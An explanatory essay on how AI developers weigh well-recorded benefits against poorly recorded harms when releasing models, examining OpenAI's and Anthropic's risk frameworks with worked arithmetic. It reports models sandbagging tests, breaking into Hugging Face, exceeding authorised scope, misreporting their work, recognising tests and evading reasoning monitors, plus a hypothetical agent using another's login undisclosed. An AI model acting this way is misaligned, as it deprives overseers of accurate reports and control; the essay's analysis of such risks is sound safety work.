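# How AI labs weigh observed benefits against unobserved harms when they decide on a release

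## Release decisions and why their two sides are recorded unequally

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a model available, to whom, in what form and with what safeguards. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. In each decision, the developer weighs benefits against harms. Subscriptions, usage figures, hours saved and praise from users provide good records of the benefits, but many of the harms are poorly recorded because they are spread thinly across many people, appear late or can't be traced to the model. A developer that relies on these records may therefore conclude that a model does more good than harm when the opposite is true.

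### What a developer can choose

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also rejects the common description of the choice as open versus closed, calling it a false dichotomy. The five options that matter most for weighing benefits against harms are no release, gated access, staged release, general access and open weights.

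No release means that the developer keeps the model for its own staff. Most public releases follow some internal use anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a path from research in sealed-off computing environments, through internal deployment under close monitoring, to external deployment. Stopping before the last step is now a real possibility for the strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is evidence for that, since Mills reports that unreleased models were behind it. Outsiders also see less of internal use.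 Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

Under gated access, only approved users get the model, such as research partners or customers whose identity the developer has checked. Under staged release, the developer gives more users access in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual sequence: a few selected business customers use the model through an API (an interface that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers), then more users do, and in some cases the developer finally publishes the model itself. If a fault turns up early, the developer can correct or shut down every running copy, and the damage is smaller than if everyone had already had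 access. Under general access, anyone can sign up, but the model stays on servers the developer controls.

Publishing a model's weights differs in kind from other forms of release. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. A developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Some developers also publish the training data and source code, while others publish only the weights and the design, and the benefits and risks depend on which of these are published together.

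None of these labels determines how much good or harm a release does. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people have the computing resources and skill to use it. A simple chat window can let a malicious user with little computer knowledge use a model, whether its weights are open or closed.

### Who decides, and on what papers

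Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee has oversight. The group uses a Capabilities Report, which gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities, to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance that triggers stronger safeguards or blocks release. It also uses a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the known limitations of that evidence, and the residual risk, meaning the risk left once the safeguards are in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release. It also considers the risk that other companies' models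 already pose.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives a recent example. The company concluded that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the company had to add safeguards. The rules are also changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Framework in August.

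Other developers produce similar papers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, says developers commonly publish a system card, which gives test results and known limitations, alongside a new model. A few developers also write safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The report found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

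OpenAI's list of what a Safeguards Report should contain does not include benefits. The leadership hardly needs them there, since revenue and usage are everyday business figures. It therefore receives forecasts about a few grave dangers alongside a running count of what earlier models already do for customers.

These papers largely leave out milder harms, including diffuse ones, which are small or rare for each person but large in total and not traceable to a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets its threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model's bad advice cost 200 million people ten dollars each, the total would be $2 billion, but the harm would not meet that threshold because it did not come from a single incident. The Preparedness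 Framework has a similar gap because it tracks only dangers that are, among other things, measurable and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI handles persuasion, for example, outside that Framework, through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

### Three ways a harm stays out of the records

Some harms are missing from the record because they have not happened yet. These harms may be slow to appear. Children who rely on a chatbot for schoolwork may develop different skills and habits over several years, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is little long-term research on sustained chatbot use. Other harms may be rare. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon might be available for years before anyone tries. If the chance of a disaster is 5% a year, the first year will pass without one 19 times out of 20. Monitoring can't find these harms in advance,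 so a developer has to forecast them or leave them out.

Other harms have already happened and could be measured, but nobody has noticed them. Chatbots tend toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. A user who gets a wrong but agreeable answer has no reason to complain and may even rate it highly, in which case the lab records the harm as a benefit. Testing before release does not reliably catch such harms. Bengio and colleagues cite models tuned to sound warm that made more errors in use, even though they scored about as well as other models on standard tests.

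In the remaining cases people notice the harm but do not connect it with the model. A fraud victim knows that the money is gone, but not whether an AI model wrote the message, which model it was, or whether the fraudster would have done just as well without it. Attribution means showing both that the model caused the harm and that the harm would not have happened otherwise, and the second part requires a comparison with a world in which the model was not available. Legal responsibility is no easier to assign, because several parties are involved: the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the person who used it.

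OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident through channels that include automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, notices from regulators or the press, and review of activity on and off its platform. These channels will probably miss a harm unless it has already occurred, a person or a filter has spotted it, and it appears to involve an OpenAI model.

Benefits meet the same conditions for being recorded more easily than harms do. Most appear within seconds or days of use. Users notice them because they were looking for them, and they know which product provided them. The user is also the customer, so the benefit shows up in the developer's accounts as a renewed subscription or a larger order, even if the user never praises the product. Developers can also record a benefit without fully establishing that the product caused it. For example, they can count a satisfied programmer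 without asking whether an older tool would have done nearly as well.

The person harmed is often not a customer. When someone uses an image model to make fake intimate pictures of a classmate, the developer has an account, a log and perhaps a payment from the user, but nothing from the classmate. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, in which companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace" to their source. The same incentives presumably affect measurement, since a company that sells usage has good reason to count it carefully and less reason to pay for a study of harm to strangers, whose results may be unwelcome.

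Some benefits also go unrecorded. A patient may recover because a doctor checked a diagnosis with a chatbot, and never learn that the chatbot was involved. Some harms get more attention than their size warrants, because dramatic failures make the news. Still, harms tend to be recorded less often than benefits, especially when they are slow, spread thinly across many people, or borne by outsiders.

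### A simple model of the error

Let B be the true benefit of releasing a model and H the true harm, measured on the same scale. Let b and h be their detection rates, the shares of the true benefit and harm that end up in the decision-maker's records. The true balance is B − H, but the recorded balance is bB − hH. The records make a harmful release look good whenever H is larger than B but hH is smaller than bB.

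Suppose a release produces 100 units of benefit and 120 units of harm, and the records include 80% of the benefit but 10% of the harm. The records then show 80 units of benefit and 12 of harm, a balance of +68, while the true balance is −20.

Dividing through shows that, in general, the error occurs when H/B lies between 1 and b/h. With these rates, b/h is 8, so a release could do almost eight times as much harm as good and still have a positive recorded balance. The error comes from the gap between the two detection rates, not from low detection itself. If a developer misses the same share of benefits and harms, the recorded balance is too small but has the right sign. Either rate can be the higher one, as the last row below illustrates.

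| Case | B | H | b | h | Recorded balance | True balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms mostly missed | 100 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +68 | −20 |
| Both sides recorded equally well | 100 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −16 | −20 |
| Harms mostly missed, but very large | 100 | 850 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −5 | −750 |
| Benefits mostly missed | 100 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −28 | +40 |

In principle, the developer can correct the records by dividing each figure by its detection rate. In the worked example, this gives a benefit of 80/0.8 = 100 and a harm of 12/0.1 = 120. But the developer cannot calculate h from the records, because it depends on the harms that are missing from them. A small error in h can reverse the conclusion. If the developer believes that h is 0.15, the estimated harm drops to 80 and the release appears to do 20 units of net good. Any estimate of h above 0.12 makes the release appear beneficial.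 Estimating h requires evidence from outside the ordinary records, such as a survey of people who never filed a complaint.

Even this correction fails for harms that have not happened yet, because their detection rate and their recorded count are both zero, and no multiplier turns zero into an estimate. It is also doubtful that all benefits and harms can be measured on one scale, as the model requires. Ziosi and colleagues point out that economic losses, deaths, the erosion of trust and violations of rights may seem to have no common measure, and that developers' safety frameworks seldom explain how to combine separate risks into one overall judgement. The arithmetic still shows how large an error unequal records can produce, even when every entry is accurate.

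Withholding a model also has effects that nobody can observe. Nobody can interview the people an unreleased model would have helped, or count the frauds it would have made possible. In the worked example, withholding avoids 120 units of harm and forgoes 100 units of benefit, and neither amount is recorded anywhere. If the true harm had been 60, withholding would have caused a net loss of 40 units, also unrecorded. The developer does see its own losses in sales and competitive position. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and could not observe what would have happened if it had released it.

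Labs stage releases partly to collect some records before committing to a full release. This works best for harms that appear quickly and are fairly common. A harm that strikes one user in 100,000 will most likely not appear in a trial with 10,000 users, but it will strike about 1,000 people once the model has 100 million users. A trial of a few months will also miss a harm that takes five years to develop. Releasing a model's weights openly leaves the developer with fewer records of both benefits and harms, because people run the model on their own machines and the developer has no logs or invoices from that use.

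People hold five competing views on how a release decision should correct for the missing records. Some would set a limit on severe harm that no benefit, however well documented, could justify exceeding. Others would weigh benefits to the world against risks, and have the developer estimate both, including those it has not observed. A third group would count only the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. A fourth would also count the benefits lost by waiting, and many in this group favour releasing in steps and learning from use. The fifth would require the developer to prove to an outside party that the model is safe enough, so a gap in the records would count against release.

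## Setting a limit on severe harm

A developer with better evidence of benefits than of harms can leave benefits out of the decision. It sets in advance how much risk of severe harm it will accept and releases only models that stay below that level. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, compares this to car safety, saying that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle when it knows that the brakes sometimes fail.

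### The case for a limit

Under a limit, the developer releases only if S ≤ L, where S is the true risk of severe harm from the release and L is the highest risk the developer will accept. This rule does not use the benefit B from the earlier model or its detection rate b, so overstating the benefits, even tenfold, would not change the result.

A limit also makes commercial pressure easier to resist. When a company weighs benefits against risks, staff who want to launch can argue for a higher forecast of benefits, which is hard to disprove. A limit published a year earlier is harder for them to argue against, because the company set it before anyone knew which product it would delay. Outsiders can also partly check a limit by comparing a test score with the published threshold, but they are unlikely to be able to audit a company's estimate of all the good its model will do.

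METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed this approach in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and a slightly different set of nine stated conditions for halting a release.

The rule still depends on an estimate of S, and that estimate can be too low. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance that a release leads to a catastrophe, but its tests and forecasts capture only a tenth of the true risk. A model with a true risk of 10% is then estimated at 1% and passes. In general, if the assessment captures a share q of the true risk, the developer in practice accepts risks of up to L/q. The usual remedy is a safety margin, where the developer releases only if the estimated risk is below L/m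 for some factor m. This keeps the true risk below L if m is at least 1/q, but nobody knows q.

A limit on the risk from each model also does not cap the total risk across releases. If a company releases 20 models over several years and each carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published on May 28, explains more fully than the older Preparedness Framework how the company decides that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach to the gravest risks.

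OpenAI begins by identifying ways in which a model could cause severe harm, using its own research and advice from outside experts and governments. This has produced four categories, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For each category except manipulation, the company estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be.

It then defines tiers of ability, which describe what a model could help someone do or could do alone.

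| Category | What a model in the highest tier can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | In use |
| CBRN | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without human help | In use |
| Loss of control | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and evade monitoring | Exploratory, apart from self-improvement |
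| Harmful manipulation | No tiers described | Exploratory |

A model reaches the middle CBRN tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. That baseline is fixed, so a new model doesn't look safer just because rivals have since released dangerous ones.

OpenAI can't let a novice build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so it places models in tiers using proxy tests, which measure performance on tasks that approximate the danger. Before testing, it sets the score that would suggest the model may have reached the next tier. A low score can help rule that tier out. Because a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, OpenAI also considers evidence from experts who try to misuse the model and from outside evaluators, then makes its final finding through what it calls "a holistic judgment".

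These tests assume that a model shows what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model could deliberately underperform (sandbag) without detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that it found this under instruction, and that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a low score is weaker grounds for ruling out a tier if the model can hide its abilities.

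Safety margins are meant to absorb such errors. OpenAI treats the ability it finds in one round of testing as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model with better tools. It has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule that out. Missing evidence then counts against the model, whereas it counts in the model's favor when a developer relies on its ordinary records. But OpenAI gives no figure for the margin, so an outsider can't tell whether it is large enough.

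Finally, OpenAI decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company does not release the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes a justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For models under the EU AI Act, it updates its report if it has reason to think that events, such as a serious incident, have materially undermined this justification. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months, though it can skip one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

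A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company cited stronger resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring every external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI limits the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and there is no published number for that judgement.

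### Where benefits come in

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions benefits only in its introduction, which says that capable models create them. None of its steps calls for an estimate of those benefits. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes a determination that weighs benefits against risks.

Benefits can still influence the result, because someone has to decide what "acceptable" means. A company that cared only about avoiding harm would set the limit at zero and release nothing. A company that sets a higher limit must think something makes the remaining risk worth taking, most obviously the good the model will do. OpenAI made a judgement of this kind when it chose 50 deaths rather than 5 or 500, though it doesn't spell it out.

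Commercial pressure could also affect the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but the leaders who decide whether that has happened also see the revenue forecasts. The limit also depends on having staff to assess the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

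Under a limit on severe harm, the written procedure excludes benefits from the decision, but the people who apply it may still be influenced by them. A numerical limit with a stated margin would be harder to interpret loosely, but applying it would require a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which the proxy tests can't provide.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind uses a similar structure. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as METR described it in December 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. The levels cover misuse, AI research done by AI, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

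DeepMind's wording is closer to a measure of risk than OpenAI's. A model reaches the first CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so this level describes a consequence, whereas OpenAI's tiers mostly describe abilities. Expected harm is also harder to assess, because it requires estimating how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

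The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires developers to have limits but lets them choose the levels. Under Measure 4.1, on accepting risk, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's abilities, though a company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

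That last condition may already be a problem for OpenAI. The highest cyber tier on the scale it published in May describes almost the same abilities as the Critical threshold that GPT-6 Astra met. If Astra belongs in that tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one. Without it, OpenAI has no defined point at which a more capable model would trigger a new decision about cyber risk.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, saying that the existing text no longer fitted the systems it was building. No finished version appears to have come out by early December 2026. When it announced the rewrite, OpenAI had evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not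 been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (in the terms used above, q was too low). The company has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

A company can change the limit it sets for itself. The August rewrite made OpenAI's rules stricter, but the company could also loosen them. The existing Framework already allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

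### Harms that the limit leaves out

A limit on severe harm covers only harms that count as severe, and OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion applies to single incidents. The definition "includes" such incidents, so OpenAI could also count an accumulation of small harms as severe. The definition doesn't require this, though, and the tiers in use describe attacks, weapons and runaway systems.

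Harmful manipulation is the category that best fits the idea of diffuse harm, since a model could slightly shift the beliefs of millions of people without any identifiable victim. It is also where OpenAI has done the least. The company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories in April 2025. When OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework a year later, it called its approach "exploratory" and said monitoring after release might address these risks better than testing beforehand.

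There is a sensible reason to rely on monitoring. Whether an influence campaign succeeds depends on the accounts, the audience and the message, so a laboratory test of a model's persuasiveness may reveal little. But relying on monitoring means releasing the model first and looking for harm afterwards, through the channels that are worst at finding slow and scattered effects. Monitoring may well catch a network of fake accounts, but it is much less likely to catch a gradual change in what ordinary users believe after months of conversation.

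A company could set a limit that covers more harms than OpenAI's does. METR lists harmful manipulation among the risks in Google DeepMind's framework, and NVIDIA's covers both manipulation and unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere, which develops models for businesses, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Listing a risk is easier than deciding how much of it to tolerate, but these policies show that OpenAI's framework leaves out some harms because of how the company drew its categories.

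Defenders of the narrow limit can reply that other policies deal with milder harms, and that a framework for catastrophes shouldn't try to cover everything. OpenAI does test for many of these milder harms. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters, separate from the one on preparedness, on replies to users under 18, health advice, conversations about mental health, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

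The reply is weaker on what follows from a bad result. OpenAI's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk applies to the categories in its two frameworks, and the company has not published an equivalent rule for, say, the mental-health score. It summarises many of the other results as improvements on the previous model, saying for example that Astra answers difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently. Such comparisons show a trend but not how much harm remains, which could be large for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

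The tests also examine replies rather than harm to the people who receive them. The mental-health benchmark uses simulated users. One hallucination test uses cases that real users flagged, so it will tend to miss the agreeable errors that users never notice. OpenAI's other policies may well reduce diffuse harm, but they don't set a limit on it the way the frameworks are supposed to limit catastrophic harm.

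### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back

A recent OpenAI decision supports the reply, because the company stopped a release over behaviour outside the three categories of its Preparedness Framework. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

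Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI gave up a substantial benefit by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. The benefit and the danger came from the same trait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

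An agent updating a customer database may find that it lacks permission. A less persistent model stops and asks, while a more persistent one may find another employee's login and finish the job. The user sees a completed task and records a benefit. If the model's report leaves out its use of that login, the user has no harm to record. A model that misreports its own actions therefore makes the harm it causes harder to detect, which is a good reason to set a firm limit on dishonesty in particular.

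It is less clear that OpenAI applied such a limit. Jain spoke of a "bar", which suggests a limit that the model failed to meet. The talk of balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour suggests a trade-off, although it may refer only to how OpenAI tunes a model in training. The reported comparison with the predecessor suggests a third standard, that a new model must be no worse than the last.

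OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from early September, describes a test built after the Hugging Face break-in. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI had therefore released GPT-5.6 Sol with a serious fault before it had a test that could reveal it. A limit on severe harm could not have helped, because nobody was measuring the relevant behaviour.

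A model that is worse than GPT-6 Astra could have a small fault or a grave one. Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. In the same Science Media Centre collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and asked for a way to determine how OpenAI had reached it.

The case is good evidence that a safety test can override a launch date, but weaker evidence that the rule alone withstood commercial pressure, since the lab could also benefit publicly from being cautious at the time. Beaumont notes that the announcement came amid a wider industry push to slow down, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

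### GPT-6.2 Astra, released

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional work at lower cost. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains the evidence on danger and still uses the old Framework's tracked categories, which are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

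Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which quotes and discusses the card at length, reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

An outside test led to a change in one of those safeguards. The biosecurity group SecureBio received early access on October 26, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one of several layers.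 A limit makes this sort of check possible. The testers knew which danger to look for, and OpenAI could repair the fault before launch.

The alignment results were more mixed. OpenAI reported that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. It may be much milder, but an outsider could judge that only with all three models' scores on the same tests. Either way, OpenAI did not require its new model to match the old one on every measure of honesty.

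GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests grow more misleading as models improve. The available evidence supports this argument, since a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, which makes the same score weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. OpenAI would need a larger safety margin to keep its limit equally strict in practice.

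## Weighing benefits to the world against risks

OpenAI's written procedure leaves out benefits, although someone at the company still has to judge which risks are worth taking. A developer can instead compare a model's expected benefits and harms to the world, including effects it has not observed, release the model if the benefits are greater, and publish the comparison. Among the large labs, Anthropic has come closest to doing this.

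### The case for a published weighing

When a developer publishes only a limit, the public can't see why it chose that level. If it also publishes its reasons, critics can dispute specific parts of its reasoning, for instance by arguing that a benefit would have happened anyway or that a probability is ten times too low.

Weighing benefits against risks also distinguishes between models that a limit on risk would treat the same. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of $100 million. The first speeds up vaccine research, a benefit worth $5 billion, and the second makes slightly better holiday videos, a benefit worth $20 million. A lab that applied a risk limit would release both or neither, while a lab that weighed benefits against risks would favour releasing only the first.

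A developer can choose between forms of release in the same way. If general access would bring 100 units of benefit and 130 of harm, while gated access would bring 40 of benefit and 5 of harm, gated access is better, with a net gain of 35. Small harms also count in full, including scattered losses that fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

Weighing is vulnerable to bias because the developer makes the estimates and has a stake in the answer. Exaggerating the benefits can reverse the result, whereas it would not affect a decision based on a fixed limit on harm. If a release has a true benefit of 100 and a true harm of 120, a developer that estimates the harm correctly but overstates the benefit by a quarter will expect a net gain of 5 instead of a net loss of 20. A single total also hides who gains and who loses. For example, a girl whose classmate makes a fake intimate picture of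 her gets nothing from the hours that programmers save.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its first version dates from September 2023. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised safeguards that would reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise.

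Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

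The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. A few of its promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay that model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions. Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could, but did not promise to.

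Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the policy, effective July 8, 2026, requires each report to state whether Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. Anthropic calls this statement its risk-benefit determination. The policy's introduction specifies benefits to the world, so the company's revenue does not count as a benefit in itself.

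The policy contains little on the subject beyond that requirement. Anthropic doesn't specify how to compare benefits with risks, what evidence is needed to establish a benefit, or how far benefits must outweigh risks. It requires a fuller analysis of benefits only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the argument that other companies' models pose risks anyway. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission.

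Anthropic also doesn't have to make the determination before each release. Its Risk Reports cover all of its public models as of a certain date and do not accompany new ones. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not of its benefits. A model can therefore be on sale for months before Anthropic publicly weighs its benefits against its risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the August 2026 report, notes that the report covers the period up to July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5.

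### What Anthropic counted in February 2026

The first of these documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), assesses the company's activities as a whole. It begins with four dangers: sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations, research done by AI that upsets the balance of power, known chemical or biological weapons, and new weapons of that kind. Anthropic rates the risk from the first three as "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, and the risk from the fourth as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It does not state a probability for any of these ratings.

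Anthropic also considers the harm of speeding up the whole industry, and gives three ways in which its work may help rivals build powerful models sooner. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers, they can copy or infer Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic's commercial success draws investment and computing power into the field. Faster progress might be dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic doesn't find it obvious which effect is larger and treats the issue as a "meaningful" caveat.

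The benefits fall into three groups. The first is especially useful applications. Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, gives some socially valuable users the same level of support as its largest customers, and has built connectors that let Claude search scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had used the connectors in the previous 28 days. The second group is safety methods that other developers can adopt, such as techniques for training models to follow written principles and filters that resist jailbreaks. The third is public information, including research on jobs and elections, advice to lawmakers, and the system cards and Risk Reports themselves.

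Anthropic then concludes that its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do these things. The full version of this conclusion mentions acceleration as a caveat that is difficult to analyse, but the executive summary, which more people will read, omits the caveat.

| Item | How Anthropic entered it in February |
|---|---|
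| Four catastrophic dangers | Rated in words, from very low to low |
| Speeding up the industry | A caveat, with neither a size nor a direction |
| Scientific and nonprofit use | A benefit, with some usage figures and discounts |
| Safety methods and public information | A benefit, with examples |
| Ordinary use by paying customers | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks, job losses, self-harm, sycophancy | Left to other research and policies |

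Anthropic did not add up the items in the ordinary sense, because they have no common unit and most have no number. The best figure in the list, the 10,000 scientists, measures use, but not how many of them reached a result they would otherwise have missed, or how many would have done nearly as well with a rival's product or a library search.

The choice of comparison matters more than the missing numbers. Anthropic counts only its "differential impacts" as benefits, meaning what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. This is a sensible way to handle attribution, and it explains why the list omits ordinary use, since many customers could buy something similar elsewhere. The matching harm would be what Anthropic adds by competing. Much of that comes from accelerating AI development, which is the harm that has no estimate.

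Anthropic's assessment also treats diffuse harms unevenly. It counts the company's research on how AI affects the job market as a benefit but leaves out any job losses that Claude causes. It also leaves out sycophancy and conversations that encourage delusions, though Anthropic studies both. The company argues that concentrating on a few grave dangers produces better analysis than spreading its effort thinly. That is a fair reason to limit a risk assessment, but a comparison of benefits and harms to society should include the other harms too, even if only as rough ranges.

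The test also applies to the company rather than to any one model. Suppose Anthropic does 1,000 units of good in a year and 200 of harm, and is considering a model that would add 10 of good and 50 of harm. With the new model, the company would still pass, at 1,010 units of good against 250 of harm, but the release would leave the world 40 units worse off. To judge the release, Anthropic would have to compare the world with and without that model.

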